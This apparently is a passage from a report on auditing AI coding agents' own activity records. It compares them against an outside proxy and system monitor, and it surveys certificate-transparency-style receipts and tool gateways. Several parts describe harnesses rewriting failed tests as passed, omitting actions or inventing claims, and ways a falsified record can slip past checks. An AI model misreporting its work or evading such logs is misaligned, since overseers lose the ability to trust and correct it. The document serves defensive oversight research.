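The main experiment ran each of five harnesses twice on fourteen tasks, for 140 runs. In each task, the agent had to fix a fault in a program. Eight tasks recreated failures from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs.

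Three AI models then read the records. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and a list of the final code changes, both produced by the researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault correctly in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. With only the final code, none did better than 17%. A harness's record is therefore very useful for diagnosis, even if nobody can verify it.

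The models had much less to support their answers. Only 16–22% of the passages they quoted came from material the harness had not written, and all of those passages were from the two added files. The models also overrated their evidence. Gemini described 96% of its quotations as resting on more than the agent's own words, but only 41% did under the researchers' rules.

To see whether readers would notice tampering, the researchers made 115 altered copies of the records. They deleted an entry from 46 copies, changed one in 28 and invented one in 41. The models judged the altered and original copies in separate sessions. Twenty human volunteers did the same task. Three of them judged each copy, and the majority decided the verdict.

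| Reader | Altered records noticed | Original records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panels | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive because it also flagged 42% of the untouched records. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found an extreme case of this in a simulated support desk. A model that was given only the customer's request and the final reply appeared to detect 34–76% of four kinds of fault. But those faults did not affect the reply, so the model saw the same text as it would for a faultless run and could only have been guessing.

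Even Claude's 5% false-positive rate is high when tampering is rare. Suppose 100 of a deployer's 10,000 records are altered. At the rates in the table, Claude would catch about 49 of those and wrongly flag about 520 of the other 9,900, so fewer than one in ten flagged records would be altered.

These readers might do better in practice. The researchers had revised their alterations until Claude, given both copies, could identify the altered one only 58% of the time (chance is 50%), and a real forger might be clumsier. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and experienced auditors might notice more. Better instructions can also help. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step of the run, it found every fault of those four kinds and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

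But a reader can't check a step that isn't in the record. Claude noticed 66% of the invented entries but only 39% of the deleted ones. The researchers also asked it directly whether the Aider records were faithful. It flagged all 14 with the invented statement, but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. It also wrongly flagged 5 of 13 honest records, so it did little better than guessing on the omissions.

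### Building the second record

A coding harness has to call the model and act on the computer to do its job, so the researchers placed their own logging at both points:

1. A *proxy*, a program that relays messages between the harness and the model, logs every request and reply.
2. A monitor on the computer logs every program that starts, every file that changes and, in later tests, each program's *exit code*, a number that shows whether it succeeded.
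3. A third program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, so that any later edit shows.

All of this goes into a hash-chained log outside the harness, with timestamps from a public service. Comparing the two records tests whether the harness's record is accurate.

The proxy captures more than conversation. When a tool finishes, the harness normally sends its result to the model in the next request, so the proxy's log contains the model's text, its tool calls and most of the results. A program then splits both records into these units and compares their wording in both directions. With invented details, the findings might look like this:

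| Event | Outside log | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks to edit `parser.py` | Present | Present | Match |
| Model asks to delete `backup.db` | Present | Missing | Omission |
| Tool reports a failed test | "Failed" | "Passed" | Rewrite |
| Model states that it re-ran every test | Missing | Present | Fabrication |

These are the auditor's tests for completeness and occurrence. The researchers call the search for omissions the *query* and the search for rewrites and fabrications the *reverse check*. The system takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each harness because each stores its record differently.

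Some genuine entries never pass through the proxy. For example, a run may end before the harness sends the last tool result back to the model. The reverse check therefore needs a list of exemptions, or it will report such entries as fabrications.

The outside log builds on *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which monitored agents through their network traffic and their requests to the operating system. The Hearsay experiment adds a two-way comparison with the harness's own record. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for systems with several agents, proposes recording more kinds of activity, including messages between agents and changes to their stored memory. It also numbers the entries on each channel, but still assumes that nothing important happens on channels without a recorder.

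### What the comparison found

The two checks caught all 28 falsehoods in the modified Aider runs. The researchers then tried them on altered copies of other records, under conditions that came progressively closer to a real audit:

| Records | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Original 140 runs, with the rules written on the same records | 98 of 115 | Not comparable, because the checks could use the clean copy |
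| New runs with a DeepSeek model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 after more were added |
| New runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The second row shows the weakest result. With the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the reverse check wrongly flagged 37 clean records, almost a third of the total. Of these, 27 came from SWE-agent. Most of the 37 were flagged because a final tool result never went back to the model. The researchers had exempted such results for one harness and then extended the exemption to two more. The change was sensible, but they made it after reading the records, so the figure of 1 wrongly flagged record in 115 is too low.

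The third test deals with that objection. The researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. By the 3/*n* rule, this makes a false-alarm rate above about 3.6% unlikely, although repeated tasks make the sample less informative than 84 unrelated records would be. The check flagged all 199 clean records when the researchers compared them with the outside log of a different run, so the rules were not too lax to flag anything.

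The query did report omissions in 15 of those 84 unaltered records, but these were SWE-agent's missing tool calls, so they were correct findings.

The result for clean records is more likely to hold for a new model than for a new harness, because the researchers had already adjusted the rules to all five record formats. When they first applied the reverse check to SWE-agent, it flagged 27 of 28 clean records. A deployer that sets up the system for another harness should expect a similar problem with false alarms at first, probably with only a few causes.

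Exemptions can also let alterations go undetected. One of the two alterations missed in the third test changed "failed" to "passed" in a final tool result, where an exemption applied. In the last test, the scoring script could not properly read one harness's format and found only three of eight omissions. It found all eight after the researchers decoded the file, and the table uses the corrected count.

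A separate adversarial test also exposed a gap in the comparison rules, which the researchers later repaired.

### Why the log needs both sides

A harness could give the model the same false information that it writes in its record. The proxy would then log it too, and the two records would match. The researchers created this case by changing failed test results to passes before the results reached either the model or the record. The harness had a failed test to misreport in 11 of 14 runs. The exit codes revealed the false results in all 11, and there were no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

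A log of model traffic alone might also have missed some of the tool results that OpenAI's agents falsified in July. The exit code is a fairly crude check because it shows whether a program reported success but not what it printed.

More evidence can mislead a reader. In two of the runs with false test results, the agent failed to fix the fault. Claude judged both correctly from the harness's record alone, but when it also had the outside log, it said the fault was fixed. The log contained both the false results and the exit codes, and Claude apparently gave more weight to the false results. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens, but they are a reason to have a program compare the records before a person or model interprets them.

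### How often honest records mislead

The researchers also ran their checks on 365 records that nobody had altered. Most of the differences were harmless bookkeeping, such as shortened text. Only 33 records, or 9%, would have misled a reader, because they lacked something the model had written or attributed the harness's words to the model. That count is slightly low because it excludes four of the 19 GPT-5.5 runs in which SWE-agent lost tool calls. The omissions in those four fell below the query's threshold.

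SWE-agent produced 31 of the 33 misleading records. That is more than a third of its 84 records, compared with 2 of 281 for the other four harnesses combined. Most of these tools recorded short tasks well, which supports relying on ordinary logs for everyday work, but much depends on the harness. A deployer could not tell from the saved record alone that its harness was dropping calls, though a few test runs with a proxy would probably reveal it.

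### Cost and limits

Keeping the second log takes fairly few resources. It has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the harness's record. The researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the copying program saved each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

Confidentiality may be a bigger problem. The outside log contains the full text of prompts, replies and tool results, so a law firm would have a second copy of its clients' documents to protect. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed for the check and limiting who can read them and for how long. This advice is hard to follow here because the method compares wording, so it needs the text at least until the comparison is finished.

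All the tasks involved software and lasted at most seven minutes. Agents that work for days may produce other kinds of gaps. For example, Aider sometimes asks the model to summarise a long conversation, and in two runs Aider did not save the summary. Longer tasks would probably need more summaries.

The harness must also have no way around the proxy. In the GPT-5.5 tests, the researchers confined the harness to a closed network whose only exit was the proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. An agent that browses the web or sends email needs more exits, and the deployer would have to log those as well. The deployer would still need the mail system's own record to confirm that an email went out.

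The system depends on its operator being honest. The operator, usually the deployer, runs the outside log and could rewrite it. The log is therefore good protection for a deployer that distrusts its harness, but a client or regulator that distrusts the deployer has less reason to accept it.

### The provider's copy of the model calls

The model's provider can supply another record. OpenAI, which runs GPT-5.5, had stored its own copies of the 708 model calls in the tests with three harnesses. Dai and colleagues retrieved all of them and found that each matched the outside log byte for byte. When they repeated the two checks using OpenAI's copies, they got the same results for all 84 runs.

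If the deployer runs the harness, the provider's copy is an independent record of the conversation with the model. A client who suspects the deployer of rewriting its logs can compare them with the provider's copy, which the deployer can't change. The deployer's log is equally useful in a dispute with the provider, because the provider can't change it. A mismatch would show that one of the copies was wrong, but not which one.

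The provider's copy is less independent if the deployer has installed that provider's ready-made harness, because the provider also wrote the software that produced the first record. The deployer can still run its own proxy and monitor, which the provider would not control.

When the provider hosts the agent, it writes both the harness's log and the model logs. It could compare them to catch accidental faults like SWE-agent's, but it could also change or withhold both if it wanted to conceal something. The deployer also can't put a proxy between the two systems, because the provider runs both.

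Even an independent copy covers only the model's side. In the experiment with false test results, the provider's copy would have contained the lie, and only the monitor on the computer recorded the exit codes. If a deployer rewrote its own log of exit codes, the provider would have no record that contradicted it.

The copy may also be incomplete or no longer exist. For the two harnesses tested last, which receive the model's replies as a stream, OpenAI returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, although all of the returned copies matched. According to OpenAI's *Get chat completion*, customers can retrieve a chat only if storage was on when they created it. For another interface, the Responses API, OpenAI stores data for at least 30 days by default.

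Customers approved for OpenAI's "Zero Data Retention" option can't store these calls, because the option overrides the storage setting. A hospital might choose it to protect patients' data and so lose the outside record it needs to check the agent's own. Other deployers should fetch the copies soon after each run, because a dispute may begin long after the 30 days have passed.

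## Web certificates and receipts signed by the receiving service

A deployer cannot put its own proxy inside a provider's systems. But when a hosted agent acts on something outside those systems, the computer that receives the request can record or refuse it. Web browsers similarly refuse website certificates that have not been publicly recorded, which makes the companies that issue certificates record them.

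### The DigiNotar break-in

When a browser connects to google.com, it must check that it has reached Google and not an impostor. The site presents a *certificate*, a file that links the site's name to a public key. A company called a *certificate authority* signs the file, and the browser accepts it if it trusts that authority. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, and a mistake or break-in at any one of them can put every site at risk.

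In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to sign certificates for other people's websites. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, identified 531 false certificates, and there may have been more. Attackers used one of the false certificates, for Google's sites, to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. The certificate passed browsers' signature checks because it was signed with DigiNotar's own key.

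DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the one for Google. A user in Iran uncovered the attack in late August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fraudulent Google Certificate Put Iranian Users At Risk for Two Months* (2011).

DigiNotar's own logs were not reliable enough to establish how many false certificates existed, because the company generally kept the logs on the servers that the intruder had taken over, and someone had tampered with them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the absence of suspicious entries was inconclusive. They also found serial numbers that matched no certificate in DigiNotar's official records. Because nobody could tell which certificates were genuine, industry standards required every certificate from the affected parts of the business to be revoked. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

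### How Certificate Transparency works

The break-in prompted the introduction of *Certificate Transparency*, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts. The system does not stop an authority from signing a false certificate, but it makes the certificate visible to the site's real owner. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, describes the steps. For a site called example.com, they are:

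1. The certificate authority prepares a draft of the certificate and submits it to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically up to 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these promises in the final certificate and gives it to the site.
4. A visitor's browser checks the certificate and the promises, and refuses to connect normally if there are too few.
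5. Programs called *monitors* read every new entry in the logs and alert the owner of example.com to any certificate for its name. The owner can then see whether it asked for that certificate.

The logs are Merkle trees, so a monitor can check that an operator only ever adds entries.

The logs are useful as evidence because of the browser's refusal in step 4. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate to have promises from at least two logs with different operators, or from three logs if it is valid for more than 180 days. Without them it will "simply fail to validate". *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, an archived notice on a US government site, reports that Chrome began enforcing this in July 2018 for certificates issued after 30 April that year.

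Chrome will reject a certificate that the issuing authority leaves out of the logs, so an authority that wants to deceive Chrome's users must first submit the fraudulent certificate to a public log. AI providers face no similar constraint, because an email sent by an agent reaches the recipient even if the provider leaves it out of the activity log.

### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the certificate authority Symantec, issued a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not asked for. Google found it in the public logs and announced this on 18 September in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). At the time, Chrome required logging only for extended validation certificates, a stricter class that included this one.

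Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Sleevi (2015) reports that Google then found several more from the logs alone, with "a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec announced a further 164 certificates for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered, which meant its first count had covered less than 1% of the total. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, dates the practice to between 2009 and 2015.

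There is no sign that Symantec meant to deceive anyone, but it could not determine the extent of its problem until outsiders checked a record it did not control. In response, Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. Sleevi thought logging ordinary certificates earlier might have exposed the problem sooner.

### Weaknesses of the web's system

A dishonest log operator could sign a promise to log a certificate and never add it, or show different versions of the log to different readers. Using a formal model of the system, Treitz found that the basic design can identify the party at fault only if the log operator is honest. Chrome's rule makes such fraud harder because two operators would have to take part.

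No major browser that Treitz examined is known to check that the promised entry is in the log. One reason is privacy, since asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. Chrome partly compensates for the missing check by sending Google a random selection of promises from users who have opted in, and Google checks that the entries exist. Treitz found that this kind of audit can remove the need to trust the log.

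The site's owner also has to notice a false certificate once it is in the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare. All were in public logs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs such a log and sells monitoring to others, yet it learned of the certificates only when outsiders reported them in September 2025. Its monitoring did not raise alerts for certificates issued to bare internet addresses, and the company received too many other alerts to review by hand. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

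Logging is also much harder to enforce where software accepts unlogged certificates, as most programs that look up internet addresses do. Cloudflare therefore considers it lucky that Fina had logged these. Even Chrome stops requiring certificates to be logged if it has not received an updated list of logs for 70 days. According to the certificate authority DigiCert, Google now also requires authorities to record every certificate in at least one log, including those not meant for browsers. The deadline was 15 June 2026.

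A planned replacement would tie certificates to logs more closely. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes certificates that consist mainly of a proof that they are in a public tree, so an authority could not issue one without publishing it. Google plans to introduce them to the public web during 2027.

### Which agent actions can someone refuse?

A website has to present its certificate at every visit, so the browser gets many chances to reject one that lacks proof of logging. An agent's email is sent only once, so applying the same rule would require logging the email first and having another system check the proof before sending it.

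A deployer's mail gateway could accept an email from the agent only if it comes with a signed promise from an outside log to record the email's fingerprint. If the agent has no other way to send email, the provider could no longer hide an email by leaving it out of the log. The log would sometimes contain emails that the mail system later failed to deliver, but a deployer worried about omissions would prefer extra entries to missing ones.

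A database, a payment service or a bank could refuse unlogged requests in the same way. But nobody outside the provider can stop an agent from running code on the provider's computer or rereading a file in the provider's storage without logging it. A public website could require proof of logging before showing the agent a page, but it has no reason to.

The party that refuses must also be independent of the party being examined. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a wrapper that signs a receipt for every tool call and rejects attempts to bypass it. In 150 test episodes, the whole system added less than 6.5% to the agent's running time. The wrapper would suit a deployer that runs its own harness, but with a hosted agent, the provider would normally run the wrapper and hold its key.

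### Following one call through Sello

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a design called Sello, in which the service an agent calls signs the receipt. In Basu's design, the receipts come from the program that runs the agent's tools, and the provider of a hosted agent controls that program.

Suppose a law firm's hosted agent books a courier through the courier company's website:

1. The agent has an access token, a digital pass that lets it use the courier's service on the firm's behalf. The token contains the firm's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so nobody can substitute a different key unnoticed.
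2. The agent sends its booking request with the token. The courier's server checks the token and accepts or refuses the booking.
3. The server writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and fingerprints of the request and the response.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the firm can read it, signs the result with the courier's own key, and posts it to a public log.
5. Later, the firm searches the log for receipts labelled with its token's fingerprint. It checks that each one is in the log and carries the courier's signature, then decrypts it.

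Figuera sums up the design in four properties:

- The service that receives the call signs the receipt.
- Only the agent's owner, here the firm, can read the contents.
- The receipt goes into a public log that outside witnesses countersign.
- The owner can find and check the receipts without help from the agent or whoever runs it.

The provider does not have the courier's key, so it cannot forge or alter a receipt. If the firm finds a receipt for a booking that the provider's activity log omits, it can ask about that specific omission.

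However, the firm could not learn from the receipt where the courier went, because the receipt contains only a fingerprint of the request. If the provider's log includes the full request, the firm can compute its fingerprint and confirm that the log is correct about it. If the log omits the request, the firm knows that a booking took place and when, but has to ask the courier for the details.

The computing overhead is small. Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds of processing, and the owner can check it in about 0.28 milliseconds. Figuera measured this on a laptop with a simulated log, so the figures exclude the time needed to send receipts to a real log. A service could send them in the background after replying to the agent.

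Sello has no equivalent of a browser refusing a certificate. The courier accepts the booking before posting the receipt, and the booking remains valid even if the courier never posts the receipt.

### What Sello would miss

Figuera acknowledges that an agent produces no receipts if it does not call a participating service, so an empty log could mean that the agent was idle or that it was working without calling one. To make gaps look suspicious, certain services could issue regular receipts throughout a session, whether or not the agent calls them. Figuera has not built this, and whoever runs the agent might be able to block those receipts too.

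A service could also collude with the provider and sign a false receipt, or issue a second receipt for an old event. If several services normally take part in an action, missing receipts from the others would suggest a problem. This check helps little when the provider also runs the receiving service. For example, if Copilot opened a file in SharePoint, Microsoft would sign the receipt for its own agent's action.

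The firm's search may miss some receipts. If the log holds 20 and its operator returns only 10, those 10 will still pass every check. The firm could download the whole log and search it itself, or ask services to post to several logs. Figuera also suggests that log operators could sign a statement that their search results are complete, but Sello does not yet include this.

Encryption hides a receipt's contents, but outsiders can still see which service signed it and the label that links receipts for the same token. An outsider could see that one agent used a particular courier 40 times in a week, though not which firm the agent worked for. The provider would know the firm because it handles the token. The web's logs have a similar problem because they publish site names. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* describes ways for companies to disclose less of a name, or to exempt certificates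 that only their own machines use.

### No services have adopted it

The biggest obstacle to signed receipts is that the service has to issue them while the agent's owner gets most of the benefit. According to Figuera, no services used Sello in 2026, and none yet had a reason to start. Regulators could require receipts, customers could pay more for services that issue them, or payment systems could withhold payment until a service issues a receipt.

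The payment rule seems the most promising because it works like the browser's refusal to accept unlogged certificates. A handful of browser makers could impose logging on every certificate authority that wanted its certificates to work, but no company has that much influence over all the services an agent might call.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and finds that none has all four properties. Figuera may be a little harsh on one of them, Signet, in marking it as lacking receipts signed by the receiving service, but also writes that Signet lets a tool's server sign its responses with its own key.

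Other projects are also at an early stage. Brian Kuan's halo-record is a hash-chained log with checkpoints for an outside party to hold, but the vendor's software still controls what is recorded. Kuan says in *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) that the log's users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. In October 2026, the startup Action State launched tools for verifying interactions between agents, according to *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents* (Gillin, 2026).

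Shopping may be the easiest place to start, because buyers, sellers and payment companies already need records for disputes. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what each participant in a purchase was shown. Its headline says these records do not help a customer whose agent buys something without approval.

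### Giving the agent its own credentials

A deployer can already get records similar to receipts from the systems it owns, even if the provider hosts the agent, so it doesn't have to wait for other companies to issue receipts.

The deployer should first give the agent its own account in each of those systems, instead of lending it an employee's login. In Zhao's example, the firm could not tell whether the agent or a person had sent the fourth email. A separate account that only the agent could use would have shown which.

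Each account should allow only what the task requires. If the agent summarises documents from one folder, its account should not be able to open other folders. This limits the damage from a mistake and gives the deployer fewer places to check for unrecorded actions. The deployer can close the account without the provider's help.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It argues that a system should check each action when the agent attempts it, rather than rely on a broad permission granted at the start. The review found few documented deployments that could reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let people contest it afterwards.

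### Routing actions through a gateway

A *tool gateway* is a program that the deployer runs between the agent and the deployer's systems. The agent gets a key to the gateway, while the gateway keeps the passwords for the database, the document store and other systems. When the agent sends a request to change a client's record, the gateway checks it against the deployer's rules, logs it and passes it on.

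If the gateway cannot write a log entry, it should refuse the request. The deployer then has the same protection as a browser user, because an unlogged request has no effect. This works only if the database rejects agent requests that bypass the gateway.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software of this kind, requires each record to include the tool and its parameters, the decision and the rule behind it, any human approval, and the result. Each record must also identify the user, the service account and the agent separately. The gateway has to record refused requests too, which SWE-agent failed to save in the Hearsay experiment.

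A gateway can still allow requests that look harmless individually but do harm together. For example, an agent that is allowed to read any one client's address but not to copy the whole client list could still copy it by reading 5,000 addresses one at a time. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such accumulation one of the main unsolved problems. With a log of the requests, the deployer can at least notice the pattern afterwards.

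### A month of actions at a law firm

A hypothetical law firm uses a hosted agent that carries out 2,000 actions in March. The firm owns its document store, mail gateway and client database, and has given the agent its own account in each.

| Action | Number in March | Record the firm controls |
|---|---|---|
| Read a document in the firm's store | 600 | The store's access log |
| Send an external email | 120 | The mail gateway's log |
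| Change the client database | 80 | The tool gateway's log |
| Read a web page | 700 | None |
| Run code on the provider's computer | 400 | None |
| Save a file in the provider's storage | 80 | None |
| Submit a form on an outside website | 20 | None, except perhaps a card payment or confirmation email |

The firm's records cover 800 of the 2,000 actions, or 40%. Most of the rest are routine steps in research and drafting. The records cover 91% (200 of 220) of the emails, database changes and web forms, which are the actions most likely to affect a client.

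That 91% could be too high, because the firm knows the number of web forms only from the provider's log. If the log had left out another 20 forms, the true share would be 200 of 240, or 83%, but the firm would still calculate 91%. Reading a web page can also leak data, because an agent can put confidential text into the address it requests, which sends that text to whoever runs the site.

The firm now compares the two records of emails. Its gateway shows 120 deliveries from the agent's account and the provider's log shows 119 emails, but only 118 match:

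- Two deliveries have no entry in the provider's log. The firm should ask the provider for them, after checking that the provider did not log them under 1 April because of a time-zone difference.
- One entry has no delivery. The mail system may have rejected that email after the harness logged it, or the entry may be false.

If the firm had compared only the totals, it would have found a difference of one and missed two of the three problems. Because it can compare every delivery, it doesn't need to estimate the omission rate from a sample.

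Comparing document reads in the same way could reveal a fault like the one in Copilot's log. Microsoft's customers could not check that log against a document store of their own. This is one reason a deployer might keep sensitive files in a store that the agent's provider does not run.

The firm could increase its coverage by blocking the agent from submitting web forms and having staff submit them instead. If the provider's product allows it, the firm could also route the agent's web traffic through its own proxy. Switching off web access would remove 720 unrecorded actions but make the agent much less useful for research. None of these measures would record the code that runs on the provider's computer.

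### Costs and privacy

Mail systems, databases and document stores usually keep logs already, so a small firm can start by creating a separate account for the agent and comparing records once a month. A tool gateway takes more work, because someone has to connect it to each system and maintain it. If it breaks, the agent stops working. It also holds the passwords to several systems, so intruders have reason to target it.

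The gateway's log, like the outside log in the Hearsay experiment, is another copy of confidential data to protect. A firm could reasonably keep the full text until it has compared the records and resolved any differences, then keep only fingerprints.

If the provider disputes the gateway's log, outside checkpoints can show that the deployer has not changed the log since the checkpoints were made, but not that it was accurate when written. To show accuracy, the deployer would need a record from someone with no stake in the dispute, such as the recipient of an email or the courier company in the Sello example.
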